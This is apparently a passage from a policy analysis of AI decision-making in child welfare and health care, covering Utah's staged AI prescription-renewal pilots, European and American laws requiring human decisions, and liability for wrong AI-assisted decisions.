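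Social workers who write their own notes also leave things out, particularly at the end of a long day, and a recording may preserve the mother's explanation that a tired person would forget. But they can choose what to omit as they write, while a social worker who checks a draft has to notice that something is missing. Only the social worker who was at the meeting can do this from memory. Her manager, the next social worker and a court may have only the record, so an omission she misses can influence decisions for years.

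### Tracking a family's progress

A language model can also read the finished notes and report on the case. A large Canadian child-welfare agency worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long, and wanted to know whether software could track the families' progress. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this use of language models on closed cases, so the results did not affect any family.

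Each family had a service plan with activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers ran a small Llama model on local machines to protect confidentiality. They used it to classify whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed the family completing or working on an activity. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

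The model and the researcher agreed at 0.60 in the shortest cases (up to 145 days), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement fell to 0.40 in cases of 233 to 387 days and was 0.47 in the longest. The model mostly erred by finding progress where there was none, which it did for 26.5 percent of the irrelevant notes in the shortest cases and 47 percent in those of 233 to 387 days. An agency that relied on the model could think a family was working through its plan when the case had moved on to something else, such as a parent's arrest.

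Some of these errors would be fairly easy to fix. The researchers had removed people's names, so the model often credited one parent with what somebody else had done. An agency that ran the model on its own machines could leave the names in. A stronger model would probably also recognise the hospital acronyms that this one missed.

Other cases had no clear answer. One plan called for separated parents to work with a family mediator on custody and visits, but they were in conflict so often that the caseworker reluctantly ended up arranging the visits herself. Moon's co-authors at the agency said that management might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediating was not the caseworker's job. But they acknowledged that caseworkers often go beyond their formal duties to build trust with a family, so the notes could reasonably count. The family looks closer to having its case closed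 if the software counts the notes, and the parents appear to be ignoring the plan if it doesn't. A supervisor who sees only the progress report would still make the formal decision, but without knowing that the notes could be read either way.

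## What happened when Utah let AI systems prescribe in stages?

The physicians who supervised AMIE and the clinical officers who used AI Consult made the final decision in every case. Regulators in Utah plan instead to stop requiring a physician's approval for some prescriptions as evidence of an agent's performance accumulates, an approach called staged authorisation. Doctronic, the first company to prescribe under this plan, began renewing prescriptions there in January 2026 and was still in the first stage ten months later.

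### The regulatory relief programme

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a state rule for one company and one product, usually to find out whether the rule needs changing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this relief lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, for 12 months each time. The agency that regulates the profession must also consent, and the office may end an agreement at any time.

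Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed an agreement in October 2025. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division will not take action against the company when its AI renews a prescription within agreed limits. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed it, but may not start a drug or change a dose.

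The agreement lists 192 drugs, including vitamin D, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as excluding controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because the same memorandum proposes that patients on three of the listed blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

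### A patient's path through the system

Suppose a man is running out of lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. He creates a free account, proves his identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of his pill bottle. The software checks that the name on the label matches his and reads the drug and dose. It queries Surescripts, a national network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.

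Otherwise the AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about his other medicines, recent changes in his health and any blood tests that were due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. The man can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts about the renewal can refer it to a physician. After a limited number of renewals he must see a clinician in person or by video.

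A dispensing record shows which pills a patient collected, but not whether his kidneys are failing or a hospital told him last month to stop taking the drug. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can also measure his blood pressure, which the AI cannot do.

### Three phases, with a doctor in the first

The signed agreement moves in three phases from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. In Phase One, a physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews each one afterwards for the next 1,000 patients. In Phase Three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

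Doctronic has described a faster reduction in physician review than the state has. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune (2026) that after the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, physicians would check a random 10 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* likewise gives a 10 percent sample as the second phase and random sampling as the third. Under that plan, about 900 of the next 1,000 renewals would get no physician review. In the state's April 2026 account of Phase Two, a clinician still reviews prescriptions soon after the AI issues them.

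Early reports often left out the physician's role. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) encouraged this by calling Doctronic the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills". In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chatbot renewed prescriptions without a doctor. On the same day, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every order, though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. On 4 November, *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that a licensed practitioner still authorised every request. The pilot's original 12 months ended in October, so it is presumably running on an extension.

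### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

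The AI escalated the remaining 28 percent of requests. Those patients were offered a video or telephone appointment with a clinician, according to the state's text, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). Physicians thought 31 percent of the escalations were too cautious.

At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first reviewer would question about 65 of them, and the second would agree with the AI on about 43 of those, leaving 22 that neither would approve without more information. Without physician review, all 22 would go to the pharmacy. The other 280 requests would be escalated, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

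Most of Doctronic's disagreements with physicians might do no harm. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic analyzed its early disagreements and found none that carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits by then.

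The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. But 91 percent may be about as much agreement as can be expected. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

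Fierce Healthcare, Marginal Revolution and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* all give these percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number of cases affects how precise the percentages are. If the 91 percent came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 95 percent, but with 1,000 the range would be 89 to 93 percent.

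The reviewers were physicians who work for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to advance. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so their disagreements would not necessarily reveal questions it failed to ask. An independent review could give a random sample of cases to physicians with no stake in the result, hide the AI's recommendation from them, and compare its interview with the patient's full medical record. It could also follow patients for several months. Utah has started an independent evaluation, partly to validate the reported data, according to its slides. That validation would check whether Doctronic's counts are correct, but not whether patients were better off.

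### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose physicians find no serious error in 250 renewals. If every renewal has the same independent chance p of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 250 is (1 − p)^250. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

So finding no serious errors in 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of up to about 1.2 percent, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A system that made serious errors in 0.5 percent of cases would still have a 29 percent chance of making none in 250.

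The sources differ on what the 250 counts. In the signed agreement, it is patients. The office's published answers say it was originally 250 filled prescriptions in total and is now 250 within each medication group. The office must also approve each move to Phase Two. The new rule is an improvement because, under a single total, a group with only ten renewals among the 250 could have advanced with a bound of 26 percent. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, Doctronic now needs at least 2,250 filled prescriptions before all of them can advance.

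However, the number of prescriptions is weaker evidence than the number of patients. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the AI misunderstands such a patient's history, it may make the same mistake in every renewal, so the renewals are not independent tests. A count of filled prescriptions also leaves out the recommendations that a physician rejected, which regulators would have to examine separately.

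The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to about 2.4 percent. Some harm, such as slow kidney damage, may not appear until long after the review. The evidence also applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and after a substantial change the earlier cases would be much weaker evidence of its safety.

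The agreement also doesn't specify how often the AI must agree with physicians to pass Phase One, although it lists that rate among the benchmarks. Phase Three would be slow to reveal a rare problem. If the system made 1,000 renewals a month with one serious error, a 10 percent sample would include such an error about once every ten months.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, to adjust the dose and check for side effects or new drug interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

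The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and objected that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The state and the board later set up a joint working group.

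The reply answered the case for suspending Phase One better than it answered the board's concern about later phases. A physician's approval today is no evidence that the AI will be safe without it. In June, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current physician review but objected to letting an AI system approve renewals independently.

Much of the dispute is about what to compare the AI with. The board had in mind a careful reassessment at every refill. In a memorandum written two weeks after the board's letter, the state argues that many patients do not get one. It says that a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and that most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. The state concedes that there are few precise data on how closely doctors look at renewals, that a pharmacist may know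 the patient, and that a full medical record matters most in long-term illness.

Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* compares the AI with no treatment, citing 125,000 deaths a year among Americans who do not take their medicines as prescribed. Slow renewals cause only some of these deaths. Pavelle himself attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that included people who could not afford the drug and whom a faster renewal would not help.

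The memorandum discusses requiring patients either to share their medical records or to have a free video appointment with a clinician. The office preferred to encourage these steps and record why patients declined, partly because an estimated 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. But those adults could have met the requirement by accepting the appointment. The stronger objection is that it would exclude patients who refuse both, though nobody yet knows how many would.

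The office did tighten some rules. It removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug with dangerous side effects, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative. It also proposed that before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, the AI should ask about bruising, bleeding, interacting drugs and planned surgery, and escalate if the patient reports any of them.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a position between the board's and the company's in a March commentary. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", and approved of the early physician review, the escalation rules and the limits on using patients' data. But there was little evidence of performance before launch and no plan for an independent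 evaluation, and it was unclear who would answer for errors. Doctronic's main evidence in its proposal was a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still right.

The state has since begun an independent evaluation and appointed Mello to its healthcare AI advisory group. Mello has warned about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. That warning still applies because Doctronic hopes to add more drugs.

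### The later pilots

Utah has since authorised other companies to prescribe. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, for people already taking them. The Utah Department of Commerce bars it from renewing antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and the AI must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. August AI also handles renewals, with a physician reviewing each one in the first phase.

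Nolla Health's AI goes further by issuing a patient's first prescription. It treats mild acne in adults, using a questionnaire and a face scan, and may choose only from approved creams and other skin treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the stages as the company described them in October.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
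| Task | Renews drugs for long-term conditions | Renews psychiatric drugs | Issues first prescriptions for acne |
| Review before the prescription goes out | One physician; first 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | One physician; first 250 requests | Two physicians; first 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
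| Final stage | 5–10% sample each month | Random sample each month | 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95%, with no serious adverse events |

Legion's first pass mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. It is stricter than Nolla's, and Doctronic's 91 percent would fall well short of it, although the drugs are different. Even so, a system with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would pass about 13 percent of the time. A very high pass mark can also favor companies whose reviewers rarely object. If careful psychiatrists disagree with each other about one renewal in ten, no system can agree with all of them 98 percent of the time.

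Nolla's use of two independent physicians helps with this problem because the state can compare how often they disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. The first stage is short, though, and if 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. That uncertainty is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner, since most mistakes with the cream would be minor and the patient can see whether it works.

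### Which parts of a renewal are routine?

Doctronic has argued that renewing a blood pressure drug takes little clinical judgment if the patient has taken it for two years and nothing has changed (Medical Economics, 2026). That is true, but someone first has to establish that nothing has changed. Matching a name to a bottle, checking the dose and looking up drug interactions are routine. Whether a patient's kidneys have deteriorated is also a question of fact, but answering it may require a blood test or an examination.

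A renewal becomes value-laden when the drug still works but the patient might reasonably prefer to stop. For example, an antidepressant may have kept a man well for three years but dulled his interest in sex. Staying on it protects him against relapse, but stopping might bring back a part of his life that he misses. The AI must ask about side effects, which might reveal the problem, but its eight-step assessment doesn't include asking whether he still wants the drug. His renewal request suggests that he does, though he may be renewing out of habit. The AI could ask him directly and offer an appointment if he hesitates. The American College of Physicians says a renewal may need to take into account changed treatment goals, among other things.

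Setting the renewal date also involves a value judgment. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, and Mello fears that patients will lose this preventive care if renewal is automated, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A visit may reveal an illness nobody suspected. But requiring one before renewing a drug pressures patients who may not want the other checks, and some will go without the drug instead. Utah's limit on consecutive renewals is a compromise between these two concerns.

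The point at which the AI escalates is also a value judgment. The state has called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it, while Oskowitz sees the needless escalations as room to approve more. If a harmful renewal is 50 times as bad as a needless appointment, the AI should escalate whenever the risk of harm is above 2 percent. If it is 500 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. The agreement requires escalation above "predetermined safety thresholds" but does not specify them, so much of that choice is left to Doctronic unless the state intervenes.

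## Where does the law require a human decision?

Utah's regulators had to agree not to enforce the usual rules on who may prescribe before an AI system could renew prescriptions there. Hospitals and agencies without such an agreement must limit an agent's autonomy to what existing law allows. Some laws forbid a machine to make certain decisions. Others let it approve a request but require a person to make any refusal, and still others let it decide either way if competent people oversee it. The number of rules is growing, particularly in the United States. Tanner reported that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026.

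### Europe's ban on purely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would cover stopping someone's benefit but not sending an appointment reminder.

A machine may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Decisions based on health data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 would therefore allow an agent to adjust the blood pressure drugs of a patient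 who had explicitly agreed to it, though medical law might forbid it.

Germany has used the exception for national law in two ways. Its general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if a specific provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion or margin of judgment. That keeps most value-laden decisions with people. Its looser social security code lets an authority automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, but the authority must consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. Under that rule, the casual worker in the Robodebt example could have insisted that the agency take into account when she had earned her money.

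Green saw a loophole in the word "solely", since an organisation could add a person who approves everything. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

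The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have found out how her score was calculated, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the bank would not have known. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

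A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, emphasises that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same software could therefore be lawful in one agency and unlawful in another. The Allegheny hotline workers overrode the "mandatory" label too often for their decisions to match it in "almost all" cases. If UnitedHealth did hold its staff to the predicted lengths of stay, a European court would probably treat the prediction as the decision.

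A high rate of agreement with the score does not by itself show whether officers are making the decisions themselves, because a radiologist who studies every scan may still agree with good software 97 percent of the time. An agency could get better evidence by asking officers to decide a sample of cases before they see the score, then recording how often they change their decisions after seeing it.

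Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February. Negotiations between the governments and Parliament can start only after that.

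### Britain's move from a ban to safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since rewritten Article 22. The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let a machine make most kinds of significant decision alone. It must tell people about these decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

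The older, stricter approach still applies to health data and other sensitive information. A machine may decide alone using such data only with the person's explicit consent, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. A council could therefore automate a discount that depends only on income more easily than a benefit that depends on disability.

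The law does not clearly prohibit automated decisions even for the disability benefit. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows computers to make benefit decisions, although Counsel's *Good decision making* notes that it presumes a human is responsible for operating them. The government might rely on that Act for legal authority and argue that automation serves a substantial public interest. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government innovation office, says that automated decisions must still comply with equality and administrative law. Counsel adds that weak human oversight could amount to an unlawful fettering of discretion, which means applying a rule rigidly when the law requires an official to consider the individual case.

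The British Act deals with the nominal reviewer more directly than the GDPR does. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and the *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts, subject to a vote in Parliament, so they could decide whether an approval that takes a second or two is enough.

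Under the Act's rules for the intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated if the process gave a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. This would be true even if the human never used that opportunity.

Britain's new safeguards also rely heavily on people coming forward. Most people in the Robodebt pilots never made contact, and a right to human intervention would have done little for them unless someone had helped them use it.

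### Therapy reserved for people

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada passed their laws in 2025. Under the Illinois law, only a licensed professional may provide therapy, and the professional may not let AI have therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. AI may handle scheduling and billing, and may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Using AI to record or transcribe a session requires the client's written consent.

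The Illinois law exempts peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Nevada's law forbids companies from offering AI programmed to provide mental health care or representing it as able to do so, but lets therapists use AI for administrative work. A company may therefore be able to avoid these restrictions by calling its chatbot a wellness companion. People who confide in a general-purpose chatbot may get much the same conversation whether or not their state has a ban.

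The strongest reason for a ban is that a client in crisis may not notice bad advice, and no professional is present to notice it for them. But for some people, the alternative to AI is a waiting list. A ban also has no stages like Utah's, so a company with good trial results would have to persuade the legislature to change the law.

### The EU AI Act requires oversight

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, takes a different approach from Article 22. It allows "high-risk" systems but imposes duties on the companies that develop them and the organisations that use them. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital or agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

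Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. An agent could grant and refuse benefits by itself while trained officers monitored it and stepped in when necessary, an arrangement called "human on the loop". Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, so the agency would usually need a national law authorising the automated decisions.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Those in health and welfare include:

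- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, and whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance
- sorting emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

The list would cover systems like Robodebt or the formula for home-care hours in Arkansas. It does not clearly cover a tool like Allegheny's, because choosing which families to investigate differs from deciding who is eligible for a service. Software that only prepares material for an assessment can also fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. A developer might claim this exception for a tool that drafts social workers' notes, even though an omission in the notes can change a manager's decision. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)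 explains that a developer who relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system.

AI in a medical device is classed as high-risk by another route, through the EU's product safety laws, if the device needs an outside assessment. The trade association MedTech Europe had wanted the AI requirements built into the existing device rules so that companies would follow a single procedure (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Industrial machinery got an exemption, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that medical devices did not.

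None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, and the EU postponed them that July in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| New AI medical device that needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
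| Private insurer's pricing tool already in use before 2 December 2027 | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Public agency's benefits system already in use before 2 December 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

A welfare department that launches an agent in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the Act's oversight duties apply. The July amendments also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but Lewis Silkin notes that the more specific requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems remain.

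Competence and authority are good requirements, since the Allegheny workers had both. But Green would also require an agency to prove that its overseers catch errors, which the Act does not. Training overseers does not by itself prove that they catch errors, as the trial in Pakistan showed.

### American rules on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly asks whether software needs its authorisation, and does not require a human decision as such. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse images or signals, make recommendations to a health professional, and let the professional independently review the basis for them, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

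In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA interprets these conditions more generously than it did in 2022, when it expected exempt software to offer the doctor a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

An agent that recommends a drug to a doctor and explains why may therefore reach the market without FDA review. An agent that tells a patient to change the dose, or changes it automatically, falls outside this exemption, but its developer can still seek authorisation, as the makers of IDx-DR did. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep a doctor involved. However, it depends on the doctor being able to check the software's reasons, and the false-reliance study suggests that cited sources can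 make wrong advice more persuasive.

### Laws that reserve refusals for a clinician

State insurance laws focus on decisions to refuse or limit care. California already required a physician or another competent licensed professional to decide any refusal based on medical necessity. Its Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, adds that AI may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. Insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but it must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. The law is widely understood to allow automated approvals, although one sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician.

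Texas Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, prohibits insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", as Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The state's insurance department may audit insurers' systems, and insurers may still use AI for administrative work and to look for fraud. If a reviewer refuses treatment largely because software gave the request a low score, a Texas court might conclude that the software "partly" made the decision, much as the European court did with SCHUFA's scores.

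Neither law covers everyone. Federal law generally exempts self-funded employer health plans from state insurance rules, and most Americans with insurance through a job are in such plans.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing a similar division of labour in a model called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), due to run in six states from 2026 to 2031. Technology companies use AI to review advance requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and arthroscopic surgery for knee arthritis. Software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's requirements. A doctor who skips the advance request can still treat the patient, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

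The companies receive a share of the money their reviews save, adjusted for their performance. A clinician who works for such a company can approve a doubtful request, but her employer earns more if she refuses it. Requiring a human to make the refusal does not remove that conflict of interest.

### Should a machine be allowed to approve but not refuse?

Under these insurance rules, a machine may approve a request but only a person may refuse one. Similarly, British law restricts automated decisions by the police and other law enforcement bodies only if the decisions have an adverse effect. A hypothetical insurer that receives 10,000 requests a month and has 500 hours of doctors' time illustrates the appeal. If doctors review every request, they can spend three minutes on each. If an agent approves 8,000 clear cases, doctors can spend 15 minutes on each of the remaining 2,000, and most patients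 get their answer at once.

The insurer could also cut the doctors' time to 100 hours, leaving them three minutes per case. If the law required only a signature, the insurer would still comply, and so would one whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. Reviewers may also start to assume that a case deserves refusal because it was sent to them. Mixing in some requests that the agent would have approved would make that habit easier to detect.

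On accuracy alone, the asymmetric rule sometimes requires reviews that are not worth an officer's time. Suppose a wrongful refusal does 5,000 units of harm and a review takes officer time worth 20 units. If a claimant has only a 0.1 percent chance of being eligible, review prevents at most 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 units of harm on average. Even if the officer makes no mistakes, review is worthwhile only when that chance is above 0.4 percent. There are still two good reasons to review claims that look hopeless. The 0.1 percent estimate may be wrong, as it would have been for software that treated averaged income as proof of debt. A person who loses an income is also owed reasons from someone she can question.

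Legislators also have to define "refusal" carefully. When the Arkansas formula cut a disabled man's help from 40 hours a week to 25, the state could have described the result as an approval of 25 hours. An agent that isn't allowed to refuse a claim can also keep asking for another document until the claimant gives up. California's ban on automated delays and modifications addresses both problems in insurance. Benefits agencies need a similar rule that compares each decision with what the claimant requested or already receives.

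The rule works best when the applicant wants approval, bears most of the risk and has had good advice. When an insurer approves an operation, it only agrees to pay, and the surgeon and patient can still decide against it. An approved prescription, by contrast, goes to the pharmacy. Brian Anderson, who leads the standards group Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that even a renewal can be risky because abnormal blood results may mean that a doctor should change or stop the drug. For such a patient, refusing the renewal is safer than letting a machine approve it.

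Doctors' organisations want human control over both approvals and denials. Pierce reports that the Texas Medical Association opposes using AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool, and that the American Medical Association wants clinical AI to work at the direction of the treating physician. Their members' work is at stake, but their position covers harmful approvals, which the insurance laws do not. It would also stop an agent from renewing a low-risk drug for someone who has no doctor.

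Approval can also harm someone other than the applicant. If a hospital asks to hold a psychiatric patient against his will, granting the request takes away his liberty. Where a service is scarce, approving one household leaves another without it. An agent in St. Louis that gave one family the last place in transitional housing would have turned away the next family without issuing a refusal.

At the neglect hotline, either decision can do harm if an AI agent makes it alone. If the agent could close reports but not open investigations, a person could spare parents a needless investigation, but nobody would check the closed reports for children in danger. Under the opposite rule, a person would check those reports, but the agent could open investigations into blameless families without review.

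## Who answers for a wrong decision, and should an AI system be licensed?

When the law requires a person to approve an AI agent's decision, that person may also take the blame if the decision is wrong. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet the operators got much of the blame.

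### One wrong prescription

Suppose a hospital's agent drafts repeat prescriptions for physicians to approve. One patient takes methotrexate for arthritis once a week. The agent misreads a specialist's letter and drafts a daily dose, which can kill. A physician who has half an hour to approve 60 drafts signs this one without opening the letter. The developer never tested the agent on drugs that people take weekly. The hospital set the physician's workload and had switched off a warning about daily methotrexate because it interrupted staff too often.

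In the United States, the physician is negligent if a reasonably careful colleague would have caught the error. The hospital usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, and may itself be negligent because of the workload and the missing warning. A claim against the developer is harder, partly because courts have not settled when software counts as a product under the strict rules on defective goods. The developer can also point out that it told physicians to check every draft.

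Contracts can shift the cost again. In a joint letter with ten other organisations, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) cites concerns that some AI vendors reserve broad contractual protections, while patients struggle to get the records that would show what happened. A vendor's contract with a hospital does not normally stop a patient from suing the vendor, but it may require the hospital to reimburse what the vendor has to pay.

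The EU has made it easier to bring claims against developers. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the loss of a benefit that an agent wrongly refuses.

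A physician who overrules an agent may also be at risk. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the standard of care may come to include AI, which would change what counts as reasonable practice. The AMA says worries about liability make physicians hesitate to adopt AI.

Value-laden errors fit this body of law badly. Suppose an agent's summary leaves out the cancer patient's remark about wanting to be at home, and the oncologist gives her the third course of chemotherapy. Many oncologists would have done the same, so the choice of treatment probably meets the standard of care. The patient could argue that she never gave properly informed consent, but that claim would be against the oncologist, not the developer whose software left out the remark.

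### Responsibility in proportion to control

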